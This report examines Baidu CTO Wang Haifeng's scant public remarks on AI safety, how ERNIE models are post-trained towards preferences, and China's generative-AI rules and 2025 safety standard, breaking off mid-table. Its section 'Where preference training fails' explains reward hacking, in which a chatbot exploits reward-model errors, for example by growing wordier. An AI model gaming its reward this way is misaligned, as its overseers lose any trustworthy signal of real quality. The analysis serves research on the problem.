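# Wang Haifeng on the safety, security and alignment of Baidu's ERNIE models

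## Wang Haifeng's role at Baidu and public statements on safety

Wang Haifeng (王海峰) is the chief technology officer of Baidu, the Chinese search and AI company. He led the development of ERNIE Bot (文心一言, Wenxin Yiyan), which Baidu released in March 2023. It was the first chatbot to run on ERNIE (文心, Wenxin), Baidu's family of large AI models.

Wang has said little in public about AI safety. For a company like Baidu, safety includes whether a chatbot produces illegal or harmful text, whether attackers can break into it, whether it behaves as its developers and users want (which researchers call alignment), and whether AI could one day cause mass harm. Most of Wang's recorded remarks come from speeches at Chinese industry conferences, and those speeches are overwhelmingly about what models can do and which industries can use them. It is also easy to mistake statements by Baidu's chief executive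 Robin Li (李彦宏), the company's publicity department or the Chinese government for Wang's own.

### Career and authority over ERNIE

*李彦宏坐镇，年轻人冲锋，老将离场*, a long article by the journalist 王 (2026) on Baidu's reorganisation, describes Wang's career in detail. Wang joined Baidu in 2010 and ran products such as search, the news feed and the mobile app, as well as the basic technologies of natural language processing, data and security. Wang helped to found Baidu's Institute of Deep Learning in 2013, put together its AI technology group in 2017 and took over the basic technology group at the end of 2018. In 2019 Wang became chief technology officer while also heading Baidu Research, the company's laboratory, and in 2023 began leading ERNIE Bot. Wang is known academically for language technology and was the first ethnically Chinese president of the Association for Computational Linguistics.

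Baidu then moved responsibility for the models away from Wang in stages. On 25 November 2025 it announced two new departments, which Pandaily's *Baidu Establishes Two New Large Model R&D Departments Reporting Directly to CEO* (2025) described the next day. Wu Tian's department would build general-purpose foundation models, and Jia Lei's would tune specialised models for business uses. Wu and Jia both reported to Robin Li. Wang remained chief technology officer, chair of the Technical Strategy Committee and dean of Baidu Research.

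In May 2026 Baidu placed a model committee, which also reports to Li, above both departments. Baidu described its members as young researchers with a deep understanding of large models, according to the technology site 雷峰网 in *百度基础模型换将，这一次把牌交给年轻人*. Wu stopped running the foundation-model department the same month, the reporter 可 later wrote in *百度集团副总裁吴甜，已离职* (2026). Sun Tianxiang, then 29, took it over in July. As a doctoral student at Fudan University, Sun had led work on MOSS, an open-source model similar to ChatGPT. Sun also joined the model committee, according to 财经网's *百度持续加码AI技术投入* (2026), a company publicity text.

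The journalist 王 interprets all this as Li taking back control of the models and reducing what Wang manages. 王 gives commercial reasons for this. Baidu had spent heavily on research, revenue lagged behind that spending, and by June 2026 ERNIE had dropped out of the ten most-used AI apps in China. Nothing in the account suggests a dispute over safety.

More people left in the autumn. Baidu confirmed Wu's exit on 29 October 2026, and several outlets reported that Liu Jing, who led post-training for ERNIE, had left by early November, as 红星资本局's *百度李彦宏最新判断：人工智能的下一幕是智能组织* (2026) noted. Post-training shapes how a model behaves after it has learned from its main body of text, so much of any alignment work happens at that stage. Baidu released its newest model, ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview, on 11 November.

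Wang's statements are therefore limited as evidence about the current models. The 2023 and 2024 speeches concern ERNIE 4.0 and closely related models, which Wang was in charge of at the time. ERNIE 5.0 was released on 13 November 2025, twelve days before the reorganisation, so it was presumably developed under the old arrangement. ERNIE 5.5 was released a year after the reorganisation. Wang may still influence ERNIE 5.5 through the Technical Strategy Committee, but a remark from 2024 is weak evidence about how Baidu trains it or restricts its behaviour.

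Wang is very probably still Baidu's chief technology officer. The journalist 王 treated Wang as holding the post in August 2026, 红星资本局's list of autumn departures does not include Wang, and no news of a change had appeared by the end of November.

### The two meanings of anquan

Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety (freedom from accidental harm) and security (protection from attack or threat). Readers have to infer from context which one a speaker means, and the context is sometimes ambiguous.

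A single news item can use 安全 to mean both safety and security. *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from 清华大学智能产业研究院, an AI institute at Tsinghua University, covers a meeting of scientists in London in April 2026. The meeting was part of a series called the International Dialogues on AI Safety in English and 人工智能安全国际对话 in Chinese, where 安全 means safety. Further down, the item includes a warning about the danger that AI-driven cyberattacks pose to 国家安全 (national security).

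In Wang's case, 安全 appears most clearly in the security sense. 王 lists Wang's early duties as 自然语言处理、数据、安全, or "natural language processing, data, security". Here 安全 is a branch of engineering listed beside data, and most likely means guarding systems and information against intruders. Translating it as "safety" would be misleading, because the job dates from years before ERNIE Bot and the phrase does not refer to how an AI model should behave.

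### Statements before ERNIE Bot

The earliest source is an interview Wang gave to the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for patents and copyright. The interview, *A Chinese Perspective on Artificial Intelligence*, is undated, but its questions concern WIPO's 2019 Technology Trends report on AI. It is in English and discusses neither safety nor security.

Two of the ten questions gave Wang an opening to discuss safety. Asked about the challenges and opportunities of AI, Wang named learning from small samples at low energy cost, the use of stored knowledge in applications, the pairing of software with chips, and the fit between AI systems and business settings. Asked whether national AI policies had an effect, Wang described policy as helping the industry through capital, intellectual property protection, training and international cooperation, and did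 not mention regulation. But the interviewer was a patent agency asking about patents and markets, and it asked nothing about harm. The interview probably shows little more than which challenges Wang thought of first.

Baidu published Baidu Research's list of ten technology trends for 2023 shortly before its developer conference of 10 January 2023. Wang headed Baidu Research at the time. Tsinghua University's *Baidu Research Unveils Top 10 Tech Trends for 2023* reproduces the English text. The eighth trend is privacy computing, which lets organisations use each other's data while balancing value against "security and trust". Security here means data protection. The ninth is "ethics in technology", under which Baidu Research predicted that explainable AI would promote mutual trust, "making reliable and controllable technology a new competitive advantage".

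These are the laboratory's words, not Wang's. In the announcement, Wang is quoted as saying that AI had become easier to apply and worked better, so the world was "ready for historic change". As head of the laboratory, Wang presumably approved the list and can fairly be said to have released a document that mentions ethics, but it would be wrong to quote the ninth trend as Wang's opinion. Even as a corporate position, it is a market forecast in which reliability and control matter because customers will want them.

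### Four abilities and general AI

After ERNIE Bot's release, Wang's main theme became that large language models bring artificial general intelligence (AI with broad, roughly human-like competence) within sight. Wang presented a version of this argument in a keynote on 21 September 2023 at an engineering conference at Tsinghua University. 环球网's *百度CTO王海峰:知识增强大语言模型具备人工智能的四项基础能力* gives the Chinese wording.

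Wang argued that four of AI's many typical abilities are basic: understanding (理解), generation (生成), logic (逻辑) and memory (记忆). He claimed that the stronger these four abilities are, the closer AI comes to general intelligence (这四项能力越强，越接近通用人工智能). Because large language models have all four, he said, they bring the first light of dawn (曙光) for general AI.

This does not explain why these four abilities should be enough. Wang gave a reason the following year, at the Beijing Zhiyuan Conference on 14 June 2024. According to the English summary in Baidu Tech Salon's *Why Large Models Signal the Dawn of General AI*, Wang said that the four underpin creativity, problem solving, coding, planning and decision-making. (The summary has "reasoning" where the Chinese reports of 2023 have "logic".) Wang also argued that AI had become more general. Early AI followed hand-written rules, statistical systems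 then learned from data, and deep learning let one kind of neural network tackle many problems. Now one model does jobs such as parsing, translation and question answering, each of which used to need its own model. Wang expected the scaling law, the regular improvement that comes with more data and bigger models, to hold for several more years.

Wang argues only about the direction of progress, and gives no date for general intelligence or threshold at which the four abilities would amount to it. The weakest step in his argument is probably the claim that planning and decision-making reduce to these four, since an agent that has to pursue a goal for weeks may need another ability, such as continuing to learn from experience. Wang also described agents as having further mechanisms for reflection and "evolution", which is a little hard to reconcile with his claim that the four abilities are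 the foundation of everything else.

In the Zhiyuan speech, after saying that general AI is getting closer and that scaling will keep working, Wang compared AI with the three earlier industrial revolutions. He argued that AI has entered mass production because deep learning is now standardised, automated and modular. The summary of the speech has no passage on safety, although someone with his views could reasonably ask what might go wrong with general AI.

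Wang made the four-abilities argument again on 9 November 2023, at a forum on AI and industrial development at the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen. *百度CTO王海峰:大模型加速产业智能化*, a Global Times report (刘 and 李, 2023), records the argument, this time with figures. ERNIE 4.0's gain in logic was nearly three times its gain in understanding, and its gain in memory was more than twice its gain in understanding. The report cites no test behind these ratios, so they are hard to interpret. Wang also proposed that model-making should work like chip foundries, with a few companies that have the algorithms, computing power and data building models and offering them to everyone else through simple platforms. Those few companies would then make most of the decisions about how models behave, a consequence the article does not mention.

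The word 安全 (safety or security) does not occur in the Wuzhen article in either sense. Nor does the article mention China's Interim Measures, its rules for generative AI services, which had been in force for less than three months. Its closest remark to safety is that Baidu's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with some independence, were capable of 可靠执行 (reliable execution), and that Baidu had to some extent achieved 白盒化 ("white-boxing") of their thinking, making it open to inspection. That could be useful for safety, since a person can check an agent more easily when its reasoning is visible. But 刘 and 李 introduce the passage with 据了解 ("it is understood"), so it may come from a Baidu briefing and not from Wang's speech. They also present it, together with self-evolution, as progress towards machines that think and act like people.

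Two speeches Wang gave in April 2024 add almost nothing on safety, but they help in judging the sources. 环球网's *王海峰称百度500万AI人才培养目标已提前达成* (2024) covers Baidu's mid-month developer conference, where Wang talked about agents, coding tools and a target of training five million AI workers. He mentioned preference learning as part of how Baidu teaches agents to make decisions and use tools. On 27 April he spoke at the Zhongguancun Forum in Beijing, and Baidu Tech Salon's English account, *Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng Discusses Latest Advances in Large Models*, repeats the remarks on agents and coding nearly phrase for phrase. Baidu Tech Salon is an event series run by Baidu's technology management department, and its English texts are condensed reposts. The match with the Chinese report suggests that these texts follow Wang's stock phrases fairly closely, but not that they are transcripts.

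### The governance session of October 2024

The 2024 World Science and Development Forum is the only event on this list with governance formally on its programme. The China Association for Science and Technology held it in Beijing on 22–24 October, and Wang attended the opening ceremony and a special session titled "AI Governance Innovation for Building International Trust in the Tech Governance Ecosystem".

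Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights from Baidu CTO Wang Haifeng* has nine paragraphs on what Wang said and did there. They cover the year's Nobel Prizes for AI scientists, the four abilities, the scaling law, ERNIE's 300 million users, an agent that gives farmers technical advice, and traffic monitoring on an expressway. Only the last sentence is about governance, where Wang said that AI development should be "people-centric", should "adhere to the principle of AI for good", and should be driven by innovation.

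This sentence is the closest thing to a statement of principle that Wang has on record, but it needs careful reading. The word "responsible", which readers may see attached to it, appears only in the summariser's introduction. The rest is very close to official language. The Chinese government's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for a people-centred approach (以人为本) and for AI for good (智能向善). Wang may well believe in both, but a speaker at a state-backed forum would probably close with those phrases anyway. The summary also attaches no measure to them, such as a test that a model must pass before release. The sentence is about the purposes AI should serve and does not address *anquan* in either sense, whether accidents or attackers.

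The brevity of Wang's remarks on governance is also more significant here than at Wuzhen or in the WIPO interview, where the organisers had asked for other topics. This event had a session on governance, yet the summary leads with his forecast that agents would set off an explosion of applications. The summary could have left out a longer passage on governance, but Baidu's own department would have had little reason to cut one, since Chinese companies readily advertise their agreement with national policy.

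Three weeks later, at the Baidu World conference in Shanghai on 12 November 2024, Wang spoke about products again. *百度文心大模型技术再升级* (环球网, 2024) reports that Wang announced 430 million users and explained how ERNIE looks up reference pictures before it draws, to make its images accurate. No statement by Wang on safety, ethics or governance from 2025 or 2026 has surfaced. Press coverage from those two years mentions Wang mainly in stories about who now runs ERNIE.

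## How ERNIE models are trained towards human preferences

In 2023, when ERNIE Bot ran on version 3.5 of the model, Wang explained on the state television channel CCTV-10 how Baidu had built it. According to Baidu Tech Salon's *Insights into Baidu's Wenxin Yiyan Large Language Model*, he said that a deep neural network first learns from huge amounts of data and knowledge to produce a pre-trained model. Baidu then uses supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and prompting to align the output with human norms, habits and values. Wang also said that knowledge, retrieval and dialogue enhancement make the answers more accurate, more up to date and clearer in their logic.

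This is probably the closest Wang has come to explaining alignment. He does not say here whose norms and values Baidu uses, or who decides whether an answer meets them. He also groups habits (how people like a chatbot to talk) with values, and the model learns both in the same way, from examples and scores.

### Supervised fine-tuning and RLHF

The formulas and numbers in this part describe the general method and do not come from Baidu.

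A pre-trained model continues text. Given a question, it may answer or write more questions, because both patterns occur on the web. For supervised fine-tuning, developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to assign a higher probability to each word of the good answer, given the words before it. The model then replies in the manner of the examples, but this training does not teach it which of two passable answers people would prefer.

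RLHF adds that information. Raters see a prompt with two answers and pick one, and a second model, the reward model, learns from many such choices to give any answer a single score. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) uses the standard formula, in which the gap between two scores predicts the choice:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

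Suppose answer A scores 2.0 and answer B scores 0.5. The gap is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that a rater will pick A 82% of the time. If the rater picks A, the training loss is about 0.2 (−ln 0.82). If the rater picks B, the loss is about 1.7, and training moves the two scores closer together.

The probability depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of −8.0 and −9.5 also give 0.82. A reward model trained this way learns which answer people like better, but the comparisons contain no information about whether either answer is acceptable. This matters for safety because one answer is still marked as better when both are dangerous.

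In the reinforcement learning step, the chatbot writes answers to a stream of prompts, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual objective includes a penalty for drifting away from the starting model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the model in training and π_ref the model it started from. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and β sets the price of moving. The best possible solution has a simple form:

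$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Real training only approximates this, and *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) treats an equivalent formula as an idealisation. The formula still helps show what the penalty does. In the example of A and B, if the starting model gives each half the time, the trained model gives A 95% of the time with β at 0.5, 82% with β at 1 and 57% with β at 5, so a heavy penalty leaves the model close to where it began.

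The formula also shows that training makes bad answers rarer without removing them. At β = 1, an answer that scores 5 points below an alternative becomes about 148 times less likely relative to that alternative. Such an answer could still appear regularly on a service with hundreds of millions of users.

In prompting, the other technique Wang named, developers put instructions or examples before the user's question to guide the model's response, without changing its parameters. Developers can change these instructions in minutes, but everything else in the conversation also influences the response and can weaken their effect.

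### Knowledge, retrieval and dialogue enhancement

Wang often presents the three "enhancements" in his talks as Baidu's particular strengths, and 刘 and 李 list them in their report of the Wuzhen speech. The fullest description is in China Daily's *The Key Technologies of Knowledge-enhanced Large Language Model* (2023), an entry for the World Internet Conference that reads like company promotion.

Knowledge enhancement combines ordinary text with stored facts. The entry puts the scale at trillions of data items and hundreds of billions of pieces of knowledge. It describes both "internalization" and "externalization", which presumably mean building facts into the model during training and supplying them from outside when it answers. Dialogue enhancement gives the model a memory of the conversation, a better grasp of context and some ability to plan the exchange. Retrieval enhancement connects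 the model to Baidu's search engine, which the entry says makes its answers more accurate and timely.

Retrieval has the clearest mechanism. A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so they hold no information about later events, and they store rare facts unreliably. In their survey *Enhancing Large Language Models with Retrieval-Augmented Techniques* (2024), Feng, Zhu and colleagues at the Harbin Institute of Technology start from these weaknesses, which they describe as outdated data and limited coverage of specialist domains. They divide the problem into deciding when to search, searching, and using the results. If all three steps go well, the model can take the answer from a retrieved page instead of its parameters.

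Baidu recommends that developers using ERNIE 4.5 paste each search result into the prompt under a numbered heading, with its title, publication date, text, web address and site name. This format appears in a copy of Baidu's instructions hosted by FriendliAI, a company that runs models for customers. The sample result is an article about the singer Jay Chou from Baidu's own encyclopedia. The date should help the model favor newer articles, and the site name gives it some basis for assessing reliability. The answer can still be false if the search misses the right page, the page is wrong, or the model doesn't use the text in the prompt.

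Factual reliability also differs from safety. A correct recipe for a poison is dangerous, and the false statements in a short story are usually harmless. Reliability and safety overlap when people act on an answer, as with medical advice. Wang's claims for retrieval concern accuracy and timeliness, not preventing harm.

### What Baidu discloses about ERNIE 4.5 and 5.0

In mid-2025, Baidu released ten ERNIE 4.5 models under a licence that allows commercial use and with open weights, so anyone can inspect and retrain them (TechNode, 2025). On the model card *ERNIE 4.5 300B A47B PT*, Baidu describes post-training as supervised fine-tuning combined with either direct preference optimisation (DPO) or "a modified reinforcement learning method" that it calls unified preference optimisation.

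DPO uses the same kind of comparisons as RLHF but needs no separate reward model. For a prompt where raters preferred A to B, training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(A \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

This is the reward-model formula, with each answer's score replaced by β times the logarithm of how many times more likely the answer has become since training began. Training therefore raises the probability of A and lowers that of B, relative to the frozen starting model. Like the reward-model formula, this is the general form and does not come from Baidu's card.

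*ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives more detail about ERNIE 5.0, a model that handles text, images, audio and video together. It is a corporate document, but also the most technical document on this subject to carry Wang's name. Wang Haifeng is the first of 438 authors. Most of the list is alphabetical and the names at the top appear to follow seniority, so his place probably reflects his seniority and does not mean that he wrote the passages on training. For ERNIE 4.5, by contrast, Baidu's suggested citation credits only the "Baidu ERNIE Team".

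ERNIE 5.0 follows the same post-training pipeline as ERNIE 4.5. Supervised fine-tuning on instruction-and-answer pairs comes first and also strengthens the model's ability to reason at length before answering. Reinforcement learning follows in several stages that combine reasoning, agent tasks and instruction following. The rewards come from an extended version of what Wang and colleagues call a "unified verifier system". In current practice, a reward can come from a program that checks the answer, a language model that grades it against a rubric, or a preference reward model. The report does not specify how ERNIE 5.0's rewards are divided among such sources, so it is hard to tell how much of the training reflects human preferences rather than correct answers to maths and coding problems.

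The report does give Baidu's own objective. The model writes a group of G answers to each question, and each answer gets an "advantage" Â, which in methods of this type measures how far its reward lies above or below the group's average. Leaving out some filters, the core is:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(s_i \hat{A}_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(s_i,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\,\hat{A}_i\big)\right]$$

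The quantity s_i measures how much an update changes the probability of answer i, adjusted for length. Clipping removes the incentive to change that probability too much at once. Many small changes can still add up to a large one, and none of the objectives printed in the report contains the standard penalty for drifting from the starting model.

Most of the section on post-training is about making reinforcement learning fast and stable. Generating answers takes more than 90% of training time, so Baidu built a buffer that starts on future questions while slow answers finish. The buffer also keeps short, easy answers from being used in training first. Baidu also had to prevent "entropy collapse", an abrupt change in how varied the model's choices are, which it traces partly to small numerical differences between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. An existing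 correction made ERNIE 5.0 collapse quickly. A revised version that filters individual tokens (word fragments) instead of whole answers kept training stable. Baidu also gives less weight to answers to questions the model has already mastered.

The last of these fixes is for questions so hard that every answer scores zero, which leaves nothing to learn from. Baidu adds the start of a worked line of reasoning to the question as a hint, then shortens the hint as training goes on. The report supports the stability fix with training curves, but gives no figure for how much any of these methods improves the finished model's scores.

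### Safety data and tests in the ERNIE 5.0 report

Wang and colleagues mention safety data once, when they describe filters that remove "low-quality and unsafe content" before pre-training. They do not define "unsafe". The section on post-training mentions no safety examples and no reward for refusing harmful requests. Baidu very probably trains on safety data anyway, since Chinese law makes it responsible for what its chatbot produces.

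One test in the report, listed among the audio results, bears directly on safety. It uses a spoken version of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to see whether the model refuses them. ERNIE 5.0 scored 99.23, but the test barely separates one model from another, since the five rival systems scored between 98.46 and 100. Post-training added only about half a point to the base model's score of 98.65. AdvBench requests are also fairly blunt, so a high score is weak evidence of how the model responds to users who disguise what they want.

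The factual results are better. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, ERNIE 5.0 scored 74.01, against 69.33 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the four rivals compared. Wang and colleagues also write that post-training raised the base model's scores on SimpleQA and its Chinese counterpart. However, their tables give no base score for SimpleQA, and the score on the Chinese test fell from 90.09 to 86.03 after post-training. The comparison may not be fair, because the base model had ten worked examples in its prompt, but the published numbers do not support the claim.

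### X1.1, ERNIE 5.1 and ERNIE 5.5

Wang announced X1.1, a reasoning model, at Baidu's 2025 developer conference. According to the news service 經濟通 (2025), he described its training as "iterative hybrid reinforcement learning". One part of the training improves performance on general tasks and agent tasks together, and the other is self-distillation, in which the model repeatedly produces data for its own further training. Wang said that X1.1 beat its predecessor X1 by 34.8% on factuality, 12.5% on instruction following and 9.6% on agent tasks.

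The article names no tests behind these figures, and it is unclear whether the gains are relative or in percentage points. If X1 had answered half the questions correctly, a relative gain of 34.8% would bring X1.1 to about 67%, while a gain of 34.8 percentage points would bring it to about 85%. All the figures measure competence rather than safety. Better instruction following can even make a model less safe if it also follows harmful instructions more faithfully.

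Baidu used a more elaborate method to train ERNIE 5.1, a smaller model that it extracted from 5.0 and released in May 2026. It wanted to avoid what it calls the seesaw effect, in which training one skill weakens another. This effect probably occurred in ERNIE 5.0. Post-training raised the model's score on one test of spoken knowledge questions from 76.61 to 84.68, but its score on another spoken question-answering test fell from 86.44 to 77.58.

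The Decoder's *Baidu's Ernie 5.1 cuts 94 percent of pre-training costs* describes the four stages of the new training recipe. After supervised fine-tuning, Baidu trains separate expert models for code, reasoning and agent tasks, each with its own reward signals. A student model then generates its own answers and learns from how the experts would have continued them. Baidu found that this made the answers too polished and too similar, so it added a final round of reinforcement learning on open-ended conversation and creative writing. i-SCOOP, a technology site that also draws on Baidu's release, says this round is meant to keep the output diverse and aligned with user preferences, where "aligned" means that users like the writing. Neither account mentions an expert model or reward signal for safety.

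With ERNIE 5.5, Baidu has made it easier for developers to do their own preference training. On 5 November 2026 it published the weights of *ERNIE 5.5 Flash Base* from before any fine-tuning, so that developers could choose how to train the model further. Flash Preview, released six days later, was the first post-trained version, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens API access to ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview* (2026). Baidu released Flash Preview's weights on 24 November, according to TechNode's *Baidu opens ERNIE 5.5 Flash Preview weights with million-token context* (2026). Developers can therefore start from the base model, which has none of Baidu's preference training, or start from Flash Preview and train over it.

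### Where preference training fails

A reward model only estimates what people want. *RRM* (2024) lists the main reasons it goes wrong: the model is too small, it was trained on too few comparisons, or it has to score prompts and answers unlike those in its training data. Reinforcement learning can then train the chatbot to exploit these errors, a problem researchers call reward hacking. Early in training, reward and real quality tend to rise together. Later, as *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) describes, the chatbot can earn more reward by exploiting the reward model's weaknesses while its answers become wordy or badly written.

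Length is the best-documented case. Earlier studies reviewed in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that an answer's length correlates strongly with its reward, and that answers tend to grow longer after reinforcement learning. This would make sense if raters often prefer thorough answers, since length is the simplest sign of thoroughness for a reward model to detect.

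The drift penalty gives only limited protection against errors in the reward model. Suppose the starting model gives a certain bad answer once in a thousand tries, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 5 points above everything else. Under the formula for the best solution, with β at 1, the trained model would give that answer about 13% of the time. Errors of this size are most likely for unusual answers. If an answer appears in only one comparison and happens to win, raising its score always improves the fit to the data, so the comparison sets no upper limit on the score. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that several mainstream methods of learning from a fixed set of comparisons have problems of this kind, and that reward hacking can occur even when the model has moved only a little from its starting point. DPO, which Baidu used for ERNIE 4.5, belongs to this family.

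Even a perfect reward model would reproduce raters' mistakes. A rater who does not know the answer may pick the response that sounds more confident, and few raters can check a long program or a legal argument in the time they have. Raters also follow their employer's instructions, so "human values" in Wang's sense would in practice mean the values in Baidu's guidelines for raters.

The problem that I would expect to grow most as Baidu turns to agents is behaviour in new situations.

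Comparisons between chat answers cover only single replies, but an agent may take dozens of steps with real tools. ERNIE 5.0 scored 78.79 on TAU2-Bench, which tests whether an agent completes customer-service tasks. That score doesn't show whether the agent would refuse a harmful task or stop if something unexpected happened partway through.

One proposed remedy for reward hacking is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that a bad answer has to score well on most of them at once. *RRM* and *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* both cite evidence that this reduces reward hacking without eliminating it. The ERNIE 5.0 report does not address the problem. For ERNIE 5.1, Baidu claims to have halved the mismatch between the software that generates answers and the software that trains on them. This keeps training stable but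 does not correct a reward that measures the wrong thing.

The most promising method Baidu already uses is checking answers with a program. BestHub's *Why Baidu’s Open‑Source Ernie 4.5 Could Redefine the Global AI Race*, a repost and so a weak source, mentions such "verifiable rewards" in the training of ERNIE 4.5's multimodal models. A program that compares a final answer with the known solution gives no credit for length or flattery. This works for mathematics and for code with good tests. But no such program can decide whether a chatbot was right to refuse a request, so Baidu still has to rely on human or model judgement for most safety questions.

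## Chinese content rules and how ERNIE meets them

Wang has described ERNIE's training as a way to align its output with human norms and values. Chinese law sets some of those norms. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, ban certain kinds of content and hold the company behind a public chatbot responsible for the chatbot's output.

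### What a provider has to do

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued the measures with six other agencies in July 2023. In *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, Sun and Zeng go through the final text and compare it with the April draft.

Article 2 covers any service open to the public in mainland China, wherever the provider is based. It exempts companies and institutions that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. A business that downloads ERNIE's open weights for its own staff is therefore probably exempt, but one that builds a public chatbot on them becomes a provider itself.

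Under Article 4, providers and users must uphold "core socialist values". They may not produce content that incites subversion, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or harmfully misleading. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a "producer of online information content", a category that Chinese regulators created for people and organisations that publish online. Sun and Zeng think this category fits providers poorly, because the user's prompt triggers the writing. The provider must also sign a service agreement with its users, but cannot use it to pass all its liability to them.

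Article 7 also requires providers to take "effective measures to improve" the quality of their training data. Article 19 lets inspectors demand details of where the data came from, how the algorithms work and what rules the provider gave the people who label training examples. Officials can therefore ask to read Baidu's instructions to its RLHF raters.

If a provider finds illegal content, Article 14 requires it to stop generating and transmitting the content at once, remove it and report it to the regulator. Article 17 also requires providers of services "with public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. A general chatbot with millions of users would very probably count as such a service.

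### What the final text softened

The draft was much harder to comply with. In DigiChina's English translation, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023), one article requires generated content to be "true and accurate". No developer could have guaranteed that, because language models sometimes produce false statements. The regulator deleted the requirement after commentators criticised it, according to the International Bar Association's *Comparative analysis of the Interim Administrative Provisions on Generative AI Services*.

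The draft also required providers to guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, while the final text requires only that they work to improve it. The draft required a security assessment of every public service, but Article 17 of the final text covers only services that could sway opinion or mobilise people. The final text also dropped fines of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, although regulators can still suspend a provider's service.

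Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023) lists three more provisions deleted from the draft: a ban on profiling users, a duty to check their real names, and a three-month deadline for retraining a model that produced forbidden content. Deleting the real-name duty may have changed little in practice, since it came from the Cybersecurity Law, which remained in force. Dropping the deadline gave developers more time for retraining, but they still have to stop illegal output immediately. Filters are the obvious way to do that, because a company can update a word list far faster than it can retrain a model.

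The final text is stricter than the draft in one respect. Sun and Zeng read Article 19 as requiring companies to hand over actual training data and algorithms during an inspection, whereas the draft asked for descriptions. They also think industry comments, including Baidu's, contributed to several of the changes. They credit Baidu but no particular executive, so their account is not evidence of Wang's own views on regulation.

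### ERNIE Bot opens to the public

After ERNIE Bot launched in March 2023, people had to apply to try it. On 30 August, Baidu received approval to open it to everyone, and it did so the next day. *Baidu AI bot gets Chinese regulatory OK* (2023), a Reuters report carried by Free Malaysia Today, called Baidu the first company to get such approval.

Baidu was at most a day ahead of other developers. Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, reports that ByteDance, Baichuan, SenseTime, Zhipu AI, MiniMax and two research institutes opened their models on the same Thursday. Eleven companies had approval by 4 September, according to a report that Sun and Zeng cite.

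The measures require an assessment and a filing, although the press spoke of approvals and licences. Sun and Zeng could not tell whether all eleven companies had to file or whether some did so as a precaution. The difference between approval and filing was probably small for Baidu, which waited for clearance before opening the service. TRT World's *China's Baidu rolls out its ChatGPT rival ERNIE Bot to public* contrasted this with Western countries, where companies could launch AI products without a regulator's consent. Clearance means that the authorities accepted Baidu's filing, but it is weak evidence about how often ERNIE Bot produced forbidden content.

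According to TechNode's *Baidu opens Ernie Bot to public after regulatory approval* (2023), Robin Li expected the release to bring in feedback from hundreds of millions of internet users, which would help Baidu update the underlying model.

### The national standard of 2025

The Interim Measures do not define how safe a model has to be, but a national standard now does so with numerical thresholds. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) (GB/T 45654-2025) sets basic safety requirements for generative AI services. The authorities issued it on 25 April 2025, and it took effect on 1 November, twelve days before Baidu released ERNIE 5.0. It builds on technical guidance from February 2024.

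The T in GB/T marks a recommended standard, so it is not binding in itself, but its introduction links it to the filing process, so any company that needs clearance has a strong reason to meet it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the text in May 2026, considers it unclear whether the authorities can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing hard and updating their models quickly.

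Baidu helped write the standard as one of several dozen drafting organisations, alongside Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud, DeepSeek, universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. Wang Haifeng is not among the main individual drafters listed in the standard.

An appendix divides the dangers into 31 types:

- Eight fall under violations of socialist core values. They include inciting subversion or separatism, harming the national image, terrorism, ethnic hatred, pornography, and false and harmful information.
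- Nine are forms of discrimination, for example by sex, age, region or health.
- Five are commercial, such as infringing intellectual property or disclosing trade secrets.
- Seven concern the rights of other people, including their health, privacy and reputation.
- Two apply to sensitive services such as medical advice, where content can be badly wrong or simply useless.

None of the 31 is about people losing control of an AI system.

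The standard applies these types from the start of training. A provider must sample each data source before and after collecting from it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the content is "illegal and unhealthy", meaning it falls under any of the first 29 types. The provider then filters the remaining data. In a manual check of at least 4,000 items, at least 96% must be clean. Annotators must be trained and pass an assessment, and a second person must approve every safety label.

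### What the pass marks allow

The standard describes three banks of questions for testing the finished model. One has at least 2,000 questions designed to draw out risky content and covers all 31 types. Another has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the third has at least 500 that it should answer. The provider updates all three at least monthly, and a tester draws a sample from each.

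| Test | Pass mark | Smallest sample | Failures allowed in that sample | Failures allowed in 500 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky content | At least 90% of answers free of all 31 risks | 1,000 | 100 | 50 |
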